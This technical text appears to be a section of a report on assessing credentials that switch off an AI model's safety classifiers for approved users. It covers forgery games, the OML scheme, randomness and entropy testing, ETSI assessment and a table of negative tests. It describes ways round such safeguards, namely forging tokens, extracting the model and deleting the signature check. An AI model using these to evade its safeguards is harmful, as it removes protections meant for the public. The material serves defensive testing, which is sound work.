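Cryptographers define the security of keyed functions such as HMAC with a similar game. CS 161's *Message Authentication Codes (MACs)*, a textbook chapter from the University of California, Berkeley, describes it as a contest between a forger and a referee. The referee picks a random key. The forger can request the correct code for any message, or ask whether a given code is right for a given message. She wins if the referee accepts a code for a message whose code she never requested. The function is secure if she has no winning strategy, even with plenty of computing time and any reasonable number of questions.

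Lecture notes from George Mason University call this property existential unforgeability under an adaptive chosen-message attack. "Existential" means that the forger succeeds by producing a code for any new message, even a useless one. "Adaptive chosen-message" means that the forger can choose each message after seeing the earlier codes. Lecture slides from the French laboratory Verimag contrast existential forgery with universal forgery, in which the forger must produce a code for a message she is given.

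Letting the tester choose device IDs can expose mistakes that a random sample would miss. For instance, if the software joins the device ID and the counter without fixed lengths, the tester can request a code for one device and submit it for another. This forgery works even though HMAC itself is sound and the tester never learned the key.

*OML* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024) adds an opened device to the standard game. The goal is a model that anyone can download and run, but that works well only with a permission token its owner issues for each input. In the paper's definition of "permission forgery resistance", the attacker gets the complete model, including its weights, and a limited number of genuine tokens. The attacker then has to produce a token for a new, random input, and wins if the model's answer is about as good as the original model's would be. The scheme is resistant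 if the chance of winning stays below a stated limit for a given amount of time and number of tokens.

Judging the model's answer instead of the token is useful for secrets trained into a model, because the attacker then wins with any key that unlocks the model, even one that is only nearly correct. But a random input makes the attacker's task harder than in the standard game, so a scheme could pass despite a flaw that affects only a few inputs. An assessor should give the tester the opened device and also let them choose the target input.

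### Getting round the check

An attacker who has the device may not need to forge anything. Cheng and colleagues define "model extraction resistance" for this case. The attacker wins by building a separate model that answers new inputs well without a token. In their simplest example, the attacker deletes the signature check from the program that runs the model.

For offline devices, the tester should also open the device and try to get unrestricted answers from it without a credential, because a scheme can pass the prediction test and still fail this one.

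Cheng and colleagues propose building the check into the model's calculations, so that removing it would ruin the model. They prove that a very strong method of hiding how a program works would make this possible, if such a method exists for these models. The system they built, OML 1.0, is weaker. They plant secret question-and-answer pairs in each copy of a model, use them to detect companies that break the licence, and make offenders forfeit a deposit. This may protect licence fees, but it can't undo the harm if a model has already given a dangerous answer.

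### Codes that only look random

An issuer may offer statistical test results as evidence that its codes are unpredictable. NIST publishes a well-known set of 15 tests, which assessors typically run on a million bits to look for patterns such as too many ones. *A Statistical Test Suite for Random and Pseudorandom Number Generators* (Bassham, Rukhin and colleagues, 2010) warns that such tests can't replace cryptanalysis, which means trying to break the generator.

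The plain SHA-256 hashes of 4,000 phones' IMEIs make about a million bits that should pass statistical randomness tests, although anyone who knows the IMEIs can compute the hashes. Saarinen points out in *NIST SP 800-22 and GM/T 0005-2012 Tests* that standard cryptographic algorithms pass these tests even without any secret input.

Saarinen also examined the example generators in NIST's document and found that they pass the tests, although none is suitable for modern cryptography. One compares the previous bit with the bit 127 places back, and outputs 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Anyone who has seen 127 bits in a row can compute all the rest. NIST (2022) decided to revise the document and reject using its tests to assess cryptographic generators.

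Statistical checks are still worth running because they can cheaply expose a faulty generator. Suppose the tester has a million eight-digit codes. If the issuer drew them at random, the expected number of matching pairs is

n(n − 1) / 2N = (1,000,000 × 999,999) / (2 × 100,000,000) ≈ 5,000

where n is the number of codes in the sample and N is the number of possible codes. Chance moves the count by about 70 either way, so a sound generator will almost always give between 4,700 and 5,300 pairs. If a faulty generator can produce only ten million different codes, the count rises to about 50,000.

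A count of zero is just as suspicious. The toy formula for SIM locks gives a million phones of one model a million different keys, so it produces no matches. The issuer may have an innocent explanation, such as discarding repeated codes, but the assessor should ask for it.

A normal number of matching pairs in the sample doesn't show that the codes are hard to compute. IMEI hashes cut to eight digits would give about 5,000 matching pairs, as would random eight-digit codes. With random 128-bit codes, the expected number is practically zero, so a single match means that something has gone wrong.

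### What ETSI asks assessors to check

In 2021 ETSI published TS 103 701, a specification for assessing products against its standard for connected consumer devices. For factory-set passwords, the assessor first studies the maker's description of how it generates them, looking for common strings, regularities such as a counter, and the obvious links to public information that the standard warns against. The passwords must also be complex enough, which ETSI links to how likely an attacker is to guess them with the information they have.

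The assessor then compares the device's actual passwords with the description, for instance by checking their length and character types. The product passes if there is "no indication" of a difference.

If the maker honestly describes how it generates passwords, an assessor who studies the description should notice a plain hash of the MAC address. But if the maker describes its passwords as random while the factory hashes MAC addresses, an assessor comparing the passwords with the description could easily miss the hashing, because the passwords would have the right length and characters. The assessor should therefore also hash each device's identifiers in the common ways and compare the results with that device's password.

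ETSI also wants assessors to attack the product. They try to guess passwords over the network and look for login routes that the maker hasn't documented. They confirm that an old password stops working after the user changes it. They may also try to switch the device to a weaker security mode. These tests make sense for an override scheme too.

The specification covers many kinds of product. Germany's information security office, BSI, considers it too generic by itself, so it has published amendments. According to BSI's *Consumer IoT*, manufacturers can use the specification to assess their own products, so a buyer who sees a good result should ask who did the testing.

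### Testing the source of randomness

A random generator gets its unpredictability from an entropy source, such as electrical noise in a chip. Turan, Barker and colleagues (2018), in *Recommendation for the Entropy Sources Used for Random Bit Generation*, which is NIST's SP 800-90B, specify how to assess one. They measure its min-entropy:

H = −log₂(probability of the most likely value)

Suppose a source outputs a number from 0 to 255. If all 256 values are equally likely, H is 8 bits. If the source outputs 0 half the time and each of the other values equally often the rest of the time, H is only 1 bit, because an attacker who guesses 0 first will be right half the time. Shannon entropy, the usual average measure, would be about 5 bits.

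The assessment requires at least a million raw samples, taken before the generator hashes or otherwise processes them. Hashing can make even a badly broken source look random, as it does with IMEIs. The developer must also explain where the unpredictability comes from and estimate how much there is.

A tester then restarts the source 1,000 times and records 1,000 samples after each restart. This can reveal a device that produces similar values each time it is switched on, a serious flaw if the device creates its own code at first use. The source fails if the entropy estimated from the restart data is less than half the first estimate. Otherwise, the tester uses the lowest estimate. The testing company UL (2019) warned that another restart check would fail some working sources more often than intended, so a failure needs investigation.

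Most issuers can buy a module whose entropy source has already passed assessment. According to atsec's *Cryptographic Testing*, sources that pass receive a certificate, which NIST lists on its website. The assessor still has to confirm that the issuing software takes its random numbers from that source and not from an ordinary generator meant for simulations.

The assessor should check the other cryptography directly. For HMAC, this means computing codes from published test inputs and comparing them with the published answers. A single wrong answer proves the software is faulty, whereas a statistical test might not detect the fault.

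### Credentials that must not work

The tester next presents credentials that the system should reject. The ordinary safeguards must apply in every case, which the tester checks by sending a harmless request that the classifiers always block for the public. The tester must first confirm that a valid credential lets this request through, because a system that rejects every credential would pass all the other tests.

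For the power company's offline server and for an online service, the tests could be:

| Test | What the tester does | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong device | Loads an authorisation that names another server | The classifier stays on, and the log records the wrong device |
| Expired | Keeps a conversation going past the time limit | The classifier comes back on during the conversation |
| Replayed | Loads a used file again, then restores an old copy of the disk and retries | The classifier stays on both times |
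| Revoked | Withdraws a credential and tries it on every route to the model | Safeguards return within the promised delay |
| Wider scope | Sends a blocked biology request with a cyber credential, then edits the file to add biology | The biology classifier blocks the request, and the edited file fails its signature check |
| No credential | Sends nothing, an empty field and a malformed code | The user gets what the public gets |
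| Server unreachable | Cuts off the entitlement record, slows its replies and makes it return errors | The user gets what the public gets, except where a documented emergency procedure applies |

Each test should change only one thing. A file copied from another server has the wrong challenge as well as the wrong device ID, so the server might reject it because of the challenge and never check the device ID. To test the device ID check, the issuer therefore has to sign a test file with the right challenge and the wrong device ID.

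The tester should also send requests that leave out optional settings. This would have revealed the risky default that applied on OpenAI's earlier models when a request named no access tier.

A service that runs on many machines needs more than one attempt per test. If one of 20 servers missed a revocation and requests go to servers at random, a single request has a 5% chance of reaching that server. The tester needs 59 requests for a 95% chance of reaching it at least once. Sending one request directly to each server is quicker, if the provider allows it.

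### What the issuer should hand over

A buyer or outside assessor can't judge a scheme from a statement that its codes are "secure and random". For an assessment under TS 103 701, ETSI requires one document that states which provisions the product meets and another with the extra information needed for testing. An issuer of override credentials should supply at least:

- the full design and source code, including the procedure for generating codes
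- a list of every secret, with how the issuer created it, where it is and who can use it
- a list of every route to the model and the safeguards on each
- certificates for the entropy source and any hardware security modules
- complete logs of the prediction and negative tests, including failures and later repairs.

The Cyber Policy Portal hosts a checklist for a product-security label, and the checklist's questions about passwords also work for override codes. They cover how, where and when the maker generates the passwords, whether the maker uses a cryptographically secure generator, and whether the passwords depend on device information such as a MAC address.

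The assessor should choose which devices and codes to test, or watch the issuer select them. An issuer that picks its own sample could leave out an old product line with a weaker scheme.

A passed prediction test means a particular tester, with a certain amount of time and money, didn't find a way to compute a new code. The test report should include how long the tester worked and what they tried. If the company used a new master key for the test, the result also can't show that the real one is sound. Someone has to check separately how the company created the real key and who has had access to it.

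These tests don't measure how well the provider vets applicants or how quickly it notices an approved user selling access. They also cover only the version tested. The provider can automate the negative tests and run them before every release. It should repeat the prediction test whenever it changes how it generates or checks codes, and test the opened device again after any change to the software that protects the check.
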